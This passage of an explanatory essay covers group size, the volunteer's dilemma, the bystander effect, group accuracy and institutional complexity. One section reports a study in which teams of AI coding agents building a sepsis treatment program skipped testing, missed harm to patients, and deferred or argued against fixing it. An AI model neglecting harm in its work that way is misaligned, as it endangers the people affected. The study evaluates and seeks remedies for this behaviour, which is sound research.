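| People | Chance that each volunteers (*b* = 5*c*) | Chance that nobody does (*b* = 5*c*) | Chance that nobody does (*b* = 50*c*) |
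|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 0.04% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 1.3% |
| 100 | 1.6% | 19.7% | 1.9% |

When the benefit is 5 times the cost, each person faces a 20% chance that nobody else will act, however large the group is. The group fails only if that person holds back too. In a pair, each person holds back 20% of the time, so the chance that the group fails is 20% × 20% = 4%. In a group of 10, each person holds back 84% of the time, so the chance is 20% × 84% = 17%. As the group grows, the chance of failure approaches 20% but never exceeds it.

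As with the 100 countries that could each spend $1 billion, more people and higher stakes have opposite effects. Going from two people to 10 makes failure about four times as likely, but making the benefit ten times as large cuts the risk for a group of 10 from 17% to 1.3%. At the higher stakes, even an enormous group fails about 2% of the time, half as often as a pair at the lower stakes. The model therefore gives little reason to worry that no country would act to deflect an asteroid, even though each might wait for another to do it, because so much would be at stake.

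People don't follow the model closely. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) tested it with groups of various sizes in *An experimental examination of the volunteer's dilemma*. As predicted, each person volunteered less often in larger groups. But the chance that nobody volunteered fell as groups grew, while the model predicted it would rise.

One reason, according to *Let Me, or Let George?* (Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo, 2017), is that some people want to be the one who helps. In the experiment, everyone in a group got $10 except one member. Anyone else could volunteer to give up $1 (or $4 in some sessions) so that this member would get the rest of a $10 bonus. The group had 30 seconds, and only the first volunteer paid. People who merely wanted someone to help would do best to wait, so the researchers took volunteering at the first possible moment as a sign that someone wanted to help personally.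 Between 15% and 36% of participants did this, depending on the cost and on whether the others would learn who had paid.

Such people make large groups safer. If 15% of people always act, the chance that nobody does is at most 0.85¹⁰, or 20%, in a group of 10, and below 1% in a group of 30. But the share of eager volunteers fell as the cost of helping rose, from 22% at $1 to 15% at $4 when donors were anonymous. The share might be far lower if helping were dangerous or ruinously expensive. Bergstrom and colleagues point out that a few eager people can't solve a problem that needs nearly everyone to take part.

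### The bystander effect

Similarly, a person is less likely to help in an emergency when others are present, which psychologists call the bystander effect. In 1968, John Darley and Bibb Latané had students talk over an intercom and then played a recording of one of them apparently having a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85% reported it before the victim's voice was cut off. That fell to 62% when they thought one other person was listening, and 31% when they thought four others were. Darley and Latané attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, meaning that each person feels less obliged to act when others could.

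The victim would not necessarily have been worse off with more listeners, though. If five people each act independently with a probability of 31%, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.69⁵, or 84%. With two people at 62%, it is 86%, and for someone alone it is 85%. So the experiment is good evidence that individuals make less effort in groups, but not that groups fail more often. Groups might do worse if people could see one another, since each might take the others' calm as a sign that nothing was wrong.

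A meta-analysis by Peter Fischer and colleagues (2011), covering more than 7,700 participants, found that the presence of bystanders reduced individual helping by 0.35 standard deviations, a small to medium effect. The reduction was smaller in dangerous emergencies, so higher stakes seem to counteract the effect of numbers, as they do in the volunteer's dilemma. Liebst, Philpot and colleagues (2020) cite the meta-analysis among the evidence against the common belief that bystanders usually do nothing.

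In *Would I Be Helped?*, Philpot, Liebst and colleagues (2020) studied security camera recordings of 219 public conflicts in the Netherlands, South Africa and the United Kingdom. At least one bystander tried to help in nine out of ten, and help was more likely when more bystanders were present. Discover Society's *The Helpful Bystander* (2019) adds that three or four people typically stepped in. It also explains that the researchers included conflicts the police never heard about because bystanders may settle a fight before anyone calls the police, so police files leave out some successful interventions.

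The recordings are consistent with the laboratory findings, because each person could be less likely to help in a larger crowd while the crowd is still more likely to include someone who helps. They don't prove that adding bystanders causes more help. PsyPost's *Cross-national CCTV footage reveals that bystanders intervene in 9 out of 10* notes that the researchers were cautious about cause and effect, and that the footage came from nightlife districts, where some bystanders had probably been drinking. The larger crowds may also have included more friends of the people fighting.

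### Diffusion of responsibility in teams of AI agents

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem among AI agents. They tested five of Anthropic's Claude models, giving tasks to either a single agent or a team of agents that all ran on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. A manager split the work into eight parts, and eight coders each wrote one part.

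The teams' programs caught fewer cases than the single agents' programs. The difference was about 59 percentage points for Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, 35 or 36 points for two others, and 1 and 5 points for the remaining two.

To find out why, the researchers had another AI model read every agent's transcript and record whether the agent:

- ran the finished program on real data
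- saw it fail to treat patients who needed treatment
- tried to fix this, said that someone else should, or argued that it didn't need fixing

The model had to support each "yes" with an exact quotation. The researchers then checked whether *any* agent in a run had done each of these things. With Mythos Preview, the teams of nine were less likely than single agents to run a basic test of their programs, less likely to find harm, and less likely to try to fix the harm they found. This is worse than the result of the intercom experiment, where having more listeners made up for the lower effort of each.

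The researchers also tried several ways of organising the team. The table shows how many more percentage points of sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged across the models. The last column shows how much of that advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it:

| Arrangement | Advantage over the ordinary team | Advantage left after adjustment |
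|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 points | 4 points |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points | 3 points |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 6 points |
| Team with a safety document | 15 points | 14 points |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 points | 12 points |

The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for making the whole program safe and could change any part of it. Having one seems to have worked because it got someone to test and repair the program. The safety document, in which the manager set out what the program had to achieve, hardly affected testing and probably just made the coders more cautious. Only using both worked reliably across the models.

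Two other ways of assigning responsibility did not reliably help. In one, the researchers told every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. In the other, coders had to report any concern to the manager, who would decide what to do. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help either, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.

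Diffusion of responsibility explained much less in a second task, writing a program that recommends news articles. Single agents' programs recommended less misinformation than teams' programs, by 12 percentage points, but 10 of those points remained after the same adjustment. A safety lead alone improved the team's score by less than 2 points, and a lead with a document improved it by about 9. Even the sepsis figures don't prove that diffusion caused the gap, because the researchers didn't control which teams tested their programs, and teams that ran tests may have been more careful in other ways.

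The experiment also changed the division of labour along with the number of agents. Each coder had instructions to write one part of the program, so a coder that left the other parts alone was following its instructions. Srinivasan and colleagues did not compare teams of different sizes, such as three and nine, with the same division of labour, so the harm may come more from splitting up the work than from the size of the team.

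Still, the success of the safety lead on the sepsis task fits the logic of the volunteer's dilemma, in which nobody may act because everyone is in the same position and can hope that someone else will step in. Telling all eight coders that they are responsible leaves them in that position, but naming one as lead changes it because the lead knows that nobody else will do the job. States have no manager who can appoint one of them, so they have to agree by treaty on who will do what.

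## Do larger groups reason worse about harder tasks?

A group can reach the wrong answer even when everyone in it makes a full effort. The oldest mathematical result on group decisions, the Condorcet jury theorem, is encouraging about large groups. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, considered a group voting on which of two options is better. Suppose each member has the same chance of being right, above 50%, and guesses independently. Condorcet showed that the majority is then right more often than any one member, and that its accuracy rises towards 100% as the group grows.

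If each member is right 60% of the time, the majority in a group of 11 is right about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101 about 98%. As the group grows, the share of correct votes tends to get closer to 60%, so it is less likely to fall below half. Larger groups do worse when members are usually wrong. If each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right about 25% of the time in a group of 11 and about 2% in a group of 101.

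Global risks could violate both of Condorcet's conditions. Most people may be wrong about a danger nobody has seen before, and officials who all read the same forecast tend to make the same mistake.

### Shared information

Kao and Couzin (2014), in *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes*, worked out what happens when voters share some of their information. They are biologists and had in mind animals choosing between two feeding sites, but the mathematics applies equally to a committee. Suppose each member relies either on an investigation of their own or on a newspaper that they all read. The investigations go wrong independently, while the newspaper misleads all its readers at once. Let *p* be the chance that a member relies on their own investigation, *r* the chance that an investigation is right, and *h* the chance that the newspaper is right.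 The expected share of correct votes is

$$\begin{cases} pr + (1-p) & \text{if the newspaper is right} \\ pr & \text{if the newspaper is wrong} \end{cases}$$

If *pr* is above one half, most members should vote correctly even when the newspaper is wrong, so a very large committee is almost always right. If *pr* is below one half, a very large committee is right only when the newspaper is, so its accuracy approaches *h*.

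For example, suppose members rely on their own investigations 70% of the time, the investigations are right 65% of the time and the newspaper is right 60% of the time. Then *pr* is 0.455, just under half:

| Committee size | Chance of being right when the newspaper is right | Chance of being right when the newspaper is wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76% | 46% | 64% |
| 3 | 85% | 43% | 68% |
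| 11 | 97% | 38% | 73% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 18% | 67% |
| 1,001 | nearly 100% | 0.2% | 60% |

The committee of 1,001 does worse than one person, even though only 30% of its members follow the newspaper. The committee of 11 does better because its make-up varies more by chance, so when the newspaper is wrong, the committee still has a fair chance of containing enough members who found the right answer themselves.

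Kao and Couzin also calculated the share of reliability combinations in which accuracy keeps rising with group size. It is 50% if everyone uses whichever source is more reliable, 18% if people use each source in proportion to its reliability, and 0% if they pick a source at random. Another version of the model has only one source, but its reliability rises and falls for everyone at once, as when a current scatters a smell in water. Larger groups are then always better in a third of cases, and an individual does best alone in most of the others. With both complications together, the share of cases that favour ever-larger groups drops to 7.6%.

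These percentages give equal weight to every combination of reliabilities, so they don't estimate how often large groups fail in practice. Kao and Couzin use "complex" to mean an environment with several sources of information and shared errors, not a problem with many interacting parts. A large committee can also easily avoid the problem by letting 11 randomly chosen members decide, or by noticing that too many members are reading the same newspaper. If members in the example relied on their own investigations 80% of the time, *pr* would be 0.52, and accuracy would eventually rise towards 100% as the committee grew.

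### Easy and misleading questions

Condorcet's other condition, that members are usually right, may hold for some questions and not for others. Using simulations and mathematical analysis, Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos found in *Wisdom of Randomly Assembled Small Crowds* that when groups face both kinds of question, those of moderate size often have the best average accuracy. Elections with surprising outcomes are an example of questions that most members get wrong, according to a summary of their journal article in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018). The Santa Fe Institute, where Galesic is a professor, puts the best size at about five to seven people for questions such as who will win an election or which diagnosis fits a patient's symptoms.

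An example shows why. Suppose 60% of questions are easy, and each member gets them right 80% of the time. The other 40% are misleading, and each member gets them right only 40% of the time. On average, one person is right 64% of the time, a majority vote among seven is right 70% of the time, and a majority vote among 101 is right only 61% of the time. The mathematics is the same as in the newspaper example, where the easy questions correspond to days when the newspaper is right and the misleading ones to days when it is wrong.

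The average hides the fact that larger groups do better on easy questions and worse on misleading ones. The group of 101 is almost never wrong on easy questions, but it is right only 2% of the time on misleading ones, where a person alone does far better. A panel of seven is a compromise, right 97% of the time on easy questions and 29% of the time on misleading ones. This suits a committee that handles many questions, such as a central bank's board. For a panel advising on a single global risk, the best size depends on whether most experts are wrong about that risk, which nobody knows in advance.

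### Teams that work together

The people in these models vote without talking. Real teams can divide up the work and correct one another's mistakes, but they also have to spend time coordinating.

Mao, Mason and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Team Size and Performance on a Complex Task*, tested this with crisis mapping, in which online volunteers read messages from a disaster area and map the damage for relief agencies. They randomly assigned 258 people to 47 teams of one to 32. Each team had an hour to go through the same 1,567 tweets about a 2012 typhoon in the Philippines and record what had been damaged and where. The researchers checked the teams' reports and compiled a list of 49 genuine events. A team's score, from 0 to 1, combined the share of its reports that were correct with the share of the 49 events it found.

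Larger teams made better maps, even though people in the largest teams put in about 30% less effort than people working alone and spent more of that effort on the easy job of discarding irrelevant tweets. Many members of the larger teams complained afterwards that there were too many people to coordinate.

A team of 32 should find more than one person would, so the researchers also compared real teams with imaginary ones, made by merging the reports of people who had worked alone. Small imaginary teams generally did better than small real ones. But once the merged reports represented more than about eight hours of work, adding more reports lowered the score, because mistakes accumulated and nobody corrected them. Among teams of 16 or more, real teams had an average score of 0.535 and imaginary teams 0.348.

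The large imaginary teams were easy to beat, since a single editor checking the merged list might have removed many of the mistakes. The experiment also had only eight real teams of 16 or 32 people. Still, it is fairly good evidence that more people can improve the result on a complicated task, even when each person does less. It can't show whether the benefit shrinks as tasks get harder, because every team had the same task.

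*Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) varied the complexity of the task instead. Participants assigned students to rooms, satisfying the students' preferences as far as possible while obeying rules such as keeping two particular students apart. A simple version had six students, four rooms and two rules, and a complex one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The researchers compared 234 people working alone with 196 groups of three who could send one another text messages. Each individual or group had up to ten minutes for each of five versions.

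Both individuals and groups did worse on more complex versions of the task. From the simplest version to the most complex, the average score fell from about 95% of the maximum to about 85%, and the average time rose from two minutes to six. But groups coped with complexity better than individuals did. The researchers put people who had worked alone into sets of three and used results from an earlier round to pick the best member of each set. Groups earned fewer points per minute than these selected individuals on simple versions, but more on the most complex version. At every level of complexity, groups lost about the same amount of time trying further solutions after finding their best one and then agreeing to stop. The time they saved in finding a good solution grew as the task became more complex.

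This result is nearly the opposite of what the scale thesis predicts for complexity, but the groups' advantage was in speed. Overall, their solutions were slightly worse than those of the highest-scoring individuals, partly because groups failed to submit the best solution they had found 14% of the time, compared with 6% for those individuals. Points per minute also doesn't account for labour, since a three-person group that finishes as quickly as one person uses three times as many working hours.

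Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, got different results when they gave a version of the same task to 85 people, mostly students, and had the groups talk by video call. On easy tasks, groups of three averaged 100% of the maximum score and individuals 94%. On harder ones, groups averaged 90% and individuals 94%. They conclude that working together reduced performance on the harder tasks, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). Even that figure overstates the evidence, because the analysis counted the 21 people who did the harder tasks in groups as separate cases, although they gave only seven joint answers, one per group.

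### Which tasks suit groups?

Both experiments used a single kind of task. *The Task Space* (Hu, Whiting and colleagues, 2026) covered 20 kinds, each at three levels of complexity, with 1,231 people working alone, in threes or in sixes. Groups did better than an average person working alone in 93% of the 120 combinations of task, complexity and group size. They did better than the best of an equal number of people working alone in only 26%. This second comparison is demanding, since a manager often can't tell beforehand who will be best.

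Rising complexity had no consistent effect on the groups' lead over the average person. The lead grew on the room-assignment task, as it had in the earlier experiment by Almaatouq, who also worked on this one, but it shrank on Whac-a-Mole, a game of quick reactions.

The best predictor of a group's advantage was whether people could check an answer. Groups did very well at unscrambling words, because once one member sees the answer, the others recognise it. They did poorly on a moral dilemma. Groups also tended to have less of an advantage on tasks where people couldn't be sure a solution would work. The researchers didn't vary these features independently, so other differences between the tasks may explain part of the pattern.

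If the pattern is real, it matters more for global risks than group size does. A larger meeting will probably help scientists judging a vaccine more than a cabinet judging whether a rival state is bluffing, because the scientists can test whether the vaccine works, while the cabinet may not learn the answer until it is too late.

The losses from coordinating can also outweigh the gains. In *The cost of coordination can exceed the benefit of collaboration* (2020), people classified wildlife photographs alone or in pairs. Accuracy fell by nearly half between the least and most complex tasks, and in most situations pairs did no better than individuals. However, there is some evidence that people can judge when working together is worthwhile. *Humans best judge how much to cooperate when facing hard problems* reports an experiment in which people usually collaborated less than would have earned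 them the most, but collaborated the right amount on the hardest problems, regardless of group size.

### Team size in science

Scientific research gives evidence about work that takes months or years. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans published an analysis of more than 65 million papers, patents and software products from 1954 to 2014. They concluded that small teams tend to disrupt a field with new ideas, while large teams tend to develop existing ones. They measured how disruptive a paper is by looking at what later papers cite:

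$$D = \frac{n_i - n_j}{n_i + n_j + n_k}$$

Here *n*ᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of the works in its reference list, *n*ⱼ the number that cite both, and *n*ₖ the number that cite only works in the list. A score near 1 suggests the paper has replaced the work it built on, while a score near −1 suggests it has drawn attention to that work. Scores fell as teams grew, and most of the difference remained when Wu and colleagues compared papers that the same person wrote in teams of different sizes.

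Other researchers dispute the measure. Reference lists have become longer over the decades. The longer a paper's list, the more likely it is that someone who cites the paper will also cite something on the list, which lowers the score even if the paper is just as original. Alexander Petersen, Felber Arroyave and Fabio Pammolli reanalysed the data taking this into account. They found that the link between team size and disruption was very small, and that it turned positive for teams of eight or more. Missing data can also inflate scores. If a database has no reference list for a paper, *n*ⱼ and *n*ₖ are both zero, and the paper gets the highest possible score as soon as anyone cites it. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued that such errors largely explain the decline in disruption over time that other researchers had reported using the same measure.

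Even if Wu and colleagues are right, large teams don't necessarily reason worse. A team that used a known method to make a vaccine against a new virus might get a low score for disruption, but in a pandemic its work would be worth far more than most disruptive papers. Comparing the same person's papers also doesn't remove differences between projects, because scientists may form large teams when the idea already exists and the remaining work needs many people.

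### From one hour to several years

Short experiments can come fairly close to real work. When the typhoon struck in 2012, between 18 and 32 volunteers spent 12 hours mapping the damage from tweets. Given the same tweets, the largest teams in the experiment by Mao and colleagues scored about as well after one hour. The comparison is rough, partly because the list of genuine events came from the experimental teams' reports, so the volunteers got no credit for events those teams missed.

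The hour-long experiment probably understates the benefits of size. Mao and colleagues gave the teams no advice on how to organise themselves, and suggest that the teams had too little time to develop a useful division of labour. The volunteers' organisation began as a single team of generalists and only later formed separate teams to monitor the news, locate events and verify reports.

An hour-long task also leaves out some of the difficulties of group work. The members of each team worked towards the same score, and nobody had to train a replacement for a colleague who had left. During a response that lasts for years, experienced staff leave, departments compete for money, and the problem changes. Hu and colleagues point out that laboratory tasks are short and self-contained and need little training, which is rarely true of work in organisations.

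The experiments are therefore good evidence that more people or more complexity doesn't always make a group think worse than an individual. They provide little evidence about whether a ministry of 10,000 people thinks better than one of 1,000, because the largest team in the crisis-mapping experiment had 32 members and the groups in Hu and colleagues' experiment had no more than six.

In much larger groups, people can't all talk to one another. Rahwan (2016), in *Towards Scalable Governance*, observed that no technology could yet support sound debate among more than a handful of people. He argued that political institutions developed partly to get around such limits. In a democracy, for example, citizens leave most decisions to a government and rely on journalists and other commentators to tell them how well it is doing.

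## Can problems become too complex for the institutions that handle them?

Institutions let people work on problems too large for a single discussion, but institutions may have limits too. Several theorists have argued that problems can become too complex for the organisations responsible for them.

### Ashby's law of requisite variety

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, gave the most precise argument of this kind in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control in machines, animals and organisations. Ashby considered a regulator, which is anything that tries to keep a result steady despite disturbances, such as a thermostat or a central bank. His law of requisite variety sets a minimum on the number of different outcomes:

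$$\text{outcomes} \ge \frac{\text{disturbances}}{\text{responses}}$$

Suppose a regulator has 50 distinct responses to 1,000 disturbances. However it matches them, it must use at least one response for 20 or more disturbances, because 1,000 / 50 = 20. If the same response to different disturbances always leads to different outcomes, those 20 disturbances lead to 20 outcomes, so the regulator cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below 20. To get the same outcome every time, it would need 1,000 responses.

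Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives a fuller version:

$$V(E) \ge V(D) - V(R) - K$$

Here *V* is the logarithm of the number of outcomes (*E*), disturbances (*D*) or responses (*R*). In the example, 6.91 − 3.91 = 3.00, which is the natural logarithm of 20. The extra term, *K*, stands for buffering, which is passive protection that absorbs disturbances before the regulator has to act. Thick walls, for instance, even out small changes in the weather, so a thermostat has fewer to correct. If buffering removed the differences within each group of 20 disturbances, only 50 kinds would be left, and 50 responses could be enough.

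Principia Cybernetica rejects the often-quoted version of the law that leaves out *K*, under which a regulator always needs as many responses as there are disturbances. It gives the example of a bacterium, which has only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movement. These are normally enough for it to find food and avoid poisons in a complicated environment.

Another of the law's assumptions, that different disturbances need different responses, is often false. Chlorine in the water supply kills the bacteria that cause cholera and typhoid, so waterworks operators don't need to know which are present. Governments can also combine responses. Ten measures that can each be turned on or off give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible combinations, though not all of them will have usefully different effects. Finally, the law concerns the number of different outcomes, regardless of how bad they are.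 A dam that holds a river at 20 different heights still prevents flooding if all 20 are below the top of the banks.

In other ways the law understates how hard regulation is, because it gives only the minimum number of responses a regulator needs. A regulator with plenty of responses will still fail if it can't tell which disturbance it faces, or finds out too late. The mathematics is sound, but nobody can count the distinct disturbances facing a health ministry, so we can't use the law to determine whether the ministry has too few responses.

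### Hierarchies and networks

In *Complexity Rising*, the physicist Yaneer Bar-Yam makes a related argument about organisations. He measures a system's complexity by how much information it takes to describe its behaviour. In an idealised hierarchy, two workers can coordinate only through a boss they share, however far up that boss is, so every effect that one part of the organisation has on another must pass through a controller. He concludes that the organisation's coordinated behaviour can be no more complex than one person can handle. A Roman legion could still have a large effect because thousands of soldiers did the same simple thing, such as marching in the direction their commander chose.

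The limit applies only to work that has to be coordinated. The combined work of ten thousand scientists studying unrelated questions is far too complex for any one person to direct, but nobody has to direct it.

A made-up ministry shows how the limit can bite. Suppose every pair of departments has one question a week to settle between them, and the minister has time for 100 questions:

| Departments | Questions a week if all go to the minister | Questions a week for each department if they deal directly |
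|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 4 |
| 10 | 45 | 9 |
| 20 | 190 | 19 |
| 40 | 780 | 39 |

With 20 departments, the minister falls behind. Deputies can help by settling questions within their own groups of departments, but questions between groups still go to the top. Bar-Yam accepts that giving each manager fewer people helps, but only until the coordination required exceeds what one person can handle. Direct links between departments avoid the bottleneck. He compares this to the brain, which can do far more complex things than any single neuron because its neurons form a network.

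Bar-Yam's best example is a city's food supply. Thousands of shops and restaurants need different goods at different times, from suppliers with different lorries and warehouses. No one directs the whole system, but food arrives every day. He argues that a central planner would have to cut the number of products and shops, and that even then the right goods wouldn't arrive on time, as happened under communist governments.

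Those shortages aren't clear evidence for the limit, because poor incentives could explain them too. Bar-Yam also acknowledges that real organisations contain direct links between colleagues, so the strict limit applies to none of them. His larger historical claim is that the demands on organisations have recently become too complex for any individual to control. He supports it with examples, such as companies replacing middle managers with teams, but doesn't measure those demands. In the textbook chapter *Human Civilization II*, he recognises the further difficulty that there is only one human civilisation to study.

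The sepsis experiment with AI agents gives some small-scale evidence. Appointing a safety lead helped the teams twice as much as adding a group chat. This is consistent with Bar-Yam, since central control should fail only when no single agent can handle the entire task, and here one could. But it suggests that organisations shouldn't give up central control just because a task has many parts.

Networks also do not remove the incentive to free ride. Restaurants pay for their own ingredients and get the benefit, but a country's laboratories that detect outbreaks also benefit other countries. Countries can therefore coordinate very well on sharing information and still leave one another to pay for the laboratories.

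### The ingenuity gap

In *Ingenuity Theory*, a lecture to the Royal Society in London soon after the 2003 SARS epidemic, Thomas Homer-Dixon argued that the world was becoming too complex to manage. He defines ingenuity as practical instructions for arranging materials or people to solve problems. These instructions include designs for courts and markets as well as for laptops. A society has an ingenuity gap when it needs more of these instructions than it can produce and carry out.

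He gives several reasons why the need keeps rising. Engineers improve technologies by adding parts, as when they fitted car engines with pollution controls and computerised fuel injection. This often makes the product easier to use, but the owner needs a specialist when it breaks. Institutions grow more complicated in much the same way. Better communications also add links between systems and leave less time to react. The 1997–98 financial crisis spread from country to country because markets were closely connected.

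Homer-Dixon argues that brains, science, markets and politics all limit the supply side. Human brains evolved for a much simpler world, and people under stress tend to reduce subtle problems to two options. Some scientific problems are hard. Physicists once expected commercial fusion power by the end of the twentieth century, but at the time of the lecture it still seemed fifty years away. Markets reward the wrong inventions when prices leave out costs such as climate damage. Groups that would lose from a reform can block it, as farmers and agricultural companies did when trade negotiators tried to cut subsidies.

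Homer-Dixon measures neither the need for ingenuity nor its supply. He infers a gap between them from problems that persist, such as climate change and collapsing fisheries. But governments have known for decades that catch limits can protect fish stocks, and they often fail to set strict ones because fishing fleets object or other countries won't do the same. Homer-Dixon would count this as a political limit on the supply of ingenuity. By that standard, almost any unsolved problem fits his theory, whether or not complexity contributed to it.

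Some of the problems he mentioned have also become smaller. The crises he listed at the start of the lecture included millions of people dying of AIDS in Africa. UNAIDS, the UN's AIDS programme, estimates that annual AIDS deaths worldwide fell by about 70% between 2004 and 2024, as effective drugs reached far more patients. He also concedes that rich capitalist societies keep up with their problems better than poor ones. This fits poorly with his theory, because rich societies are generally more complex.

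### Diminishing returns to complexity

Homer-Dixon feared that societies would fail to find solutions. The archaeologist Joseph Tainter argued in *The Collapse of Complex Societies* (1988) that they can keep finding solutions and be ruined by the effort this takes. Societies respond to problems by adding officials, specialists, laws and infrastructure, all of which take labour and energy to maintain. They tend to start with the solutions that take the fewest resources and work best, so later ones take more or achieve less. Eventually a society uses so much labour and energy to maintain itself that it has no reserves for the next shock, and many of its members would be better off leaving it. It may then collapse, by which Tainter means a rapid loss of complexity.

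Tainter's main example is the Western Roman Empire. Rome's early conquests paid for themselves, and after seizing the treasury of Macedon in 167 BC it stopped collecting the direct tax on its citizens in Italy. When it ran out of rich neighbours to conquer, it had to pay for its garrisons and officials from each year's harvest. Emperors put less and less silver in the coinage, which was almost pure under Augustus and less than 5% silver by about AD 270. Later emperors enlarged the army and the bureaucracy and raised taxes to pay for them, and some peasants abandoned their land. Tainter also examined the Classic Maya and the people of Chaco Canyon in New Mexico. For modern societies, he cited evidence such as American health spending rising much faster than life expectancy.

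Diminishing returns alone don't explain a collapse. A farmer who gets less from each extra bag of fertiliser will stop buying more, and the farm can stay profitable. Tainter argues that societies can't just stop adding complexity, because new invasions, droughts and rivals keep arriving. His explanation therefore depends on these shocks, and some historians think the shocks are the main reason for collapse. Bryan Ward-Perkins argued in *The Fall of Rome* (2005) that invaders took or ravaged the provinces whose taxes paid for the army, leaving the West less able to resist the next attack.

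The Eastern Roman Empire is also a problem for Tainter's theory, because it had much the same institutions as the Western Empire and outlived it by nearly a thousand years. Tainter points out that the East was richer, and that it later recovered from heavy losses by simplifying its army and administration. Both points are reasonable, but they mean that heavy investment in complexity can lead to collapse, survival or reform, and his theory doesn't predict which. His three detailed cases are all collapses, so they can't show how often complexity leads to collapse.

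Other critics question whether these societies collapsed at all. *Questioning Collapse* (2010), edited by Patricia McAnany and Norman Yoffee, emphasises how much survived the fall of governments. Millions of people still speak Mayan languages, for example. This is a fair objection to the popular idea that these civilisations vanished, but a weaker one to Tainter's argument, which was about the loss of political organisation.

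### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that some problems don't have solutions in the way engineering problems do. They called these problems "wicked" and contrasted them with "tame" ones, such as solving an equation or a chess puzzle.

Street crime has most of the features they describe. One person blames a lack of police and another a lack of jobs, and each diagnosis implies a remedy, so people can't agree on what the problem is before they argue about solutions. Planners can never say that they have finished. A new policy changes the city, so they can't try a different one under the same conditions. People also judge the results by different values. Ashby's law doesn't apply here because it assumes that everyone agrees on the outcome the regulator should aim for.

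Critics usually object that the term "wicked problem" covers problems of very different difficulty. Rittel and Webber applied it to nearly all public policy, including where to build a freeway and how to adjust a tax rate. In *Wicked and less wicked problems* (2017), John Alford and Brian Head propose two separate scales, one for how well people understand the problem and its possible solutions, and one for how far the people involved differ in knowledge, interests and power.

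This is more useful, and it also shows that a larger problem isn't always a more wicked one. Smallpox affected the whole world, but health workers had a clear goal, a vaccine that worked, and a way to tell when they had succeeded. People trying to reduce drug addiction in a single town may have none of these.

### Are new ideas getting harder to find?

Homer-Dixon and Tainter both expected research to yield less for each unit of effort, which economists have since measured. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb defined research productivity as

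$$\text{research productivity} = \frac{\text{growth rate}}{\text{effective number of researchers}}$$

Bloom and colleagues estimated the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a highly skilled worker. The number of transistors on a computer chip has doubled roughly every two years, a steady growth rate of about 35% a year. But by 2014 it took about 18 times as many researchers to achieve this growth as in the early 1970s, so research productivity had fallen by about 94%. They also found that research productivity had declined for crop yields and several diseases. For the US economy as a whole, research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth had slowed, so research productivity had halved about every 13 years.

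The size of the fall depends on measuring progress in percentages. Adding 35% to a modern chip means adding billions of transistors, while for a chip from 1971 it meant adding fewer than a thousand. Measured in transistors, each researcher now adds far more. Percentages are the right measure for a threat that grows by a steady percentage, but not for every problem.

Chips kept improving at the same pace as the task became about 18 times as demanding, because the industry put in about 18 times the effort. Companies could afford the higher cost because people bought the chips. New antibiotics, by contrast, have low sales because doctors keep them in reserve to prevent resistance. The American company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following year.

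People who doubt that problems are outgrowing institutions can point to several ways of raising capacity. Specialisation lets a society use far more knowledge than one brain can hold, markets coordinate the specialists, and software takes over much of their routine work. The chip industry relied on all of these. But a tool that speeds up one step may do little for the whole process if another step stays slow.

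### AI and the work of checking

Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, found signs of this in research. They examined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, most of which they spent on more research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, according to Gamble's *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026), an interview with Codreanu. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, a report on the study in Scientific American, notes that AI has helped less in the laboratory.

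As with NIST's database of security flaws, a backlog of untested ideas can grow even if scientists aren't getting less done. How much harm it does depends on how well they choose which ideas to test.

Software companies have a similar bottleneck. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) describes a company that pushed its developers to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes rose 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold, so changes per reviewer roughly doubled. AI-written changes also spent about 20% longer in human review. Developers doubled their output after about nine months of using the tools, but a manager who looked only at the number of accepted changes would have missed the strain on reviewers.

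*We Ran a Research Sprint With AI* (2026) followed three teams working to a deadline. All three complained that they had no time to absorb what AI produced, and two used it less, or stopped using it, at important moments. Of 33 uses of AI in the log, the teams marked one as accepted and recorded no decision about 27. They may have considered some of the 27 but been too busy to write it down. Three teams are also too few to show how common the problem is.

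Scientists check a good deal of AI's work. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 scientists sent to ChatGPT. On average, the scientists followed up on the output after about a third of their requests. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when a request required more expertise.

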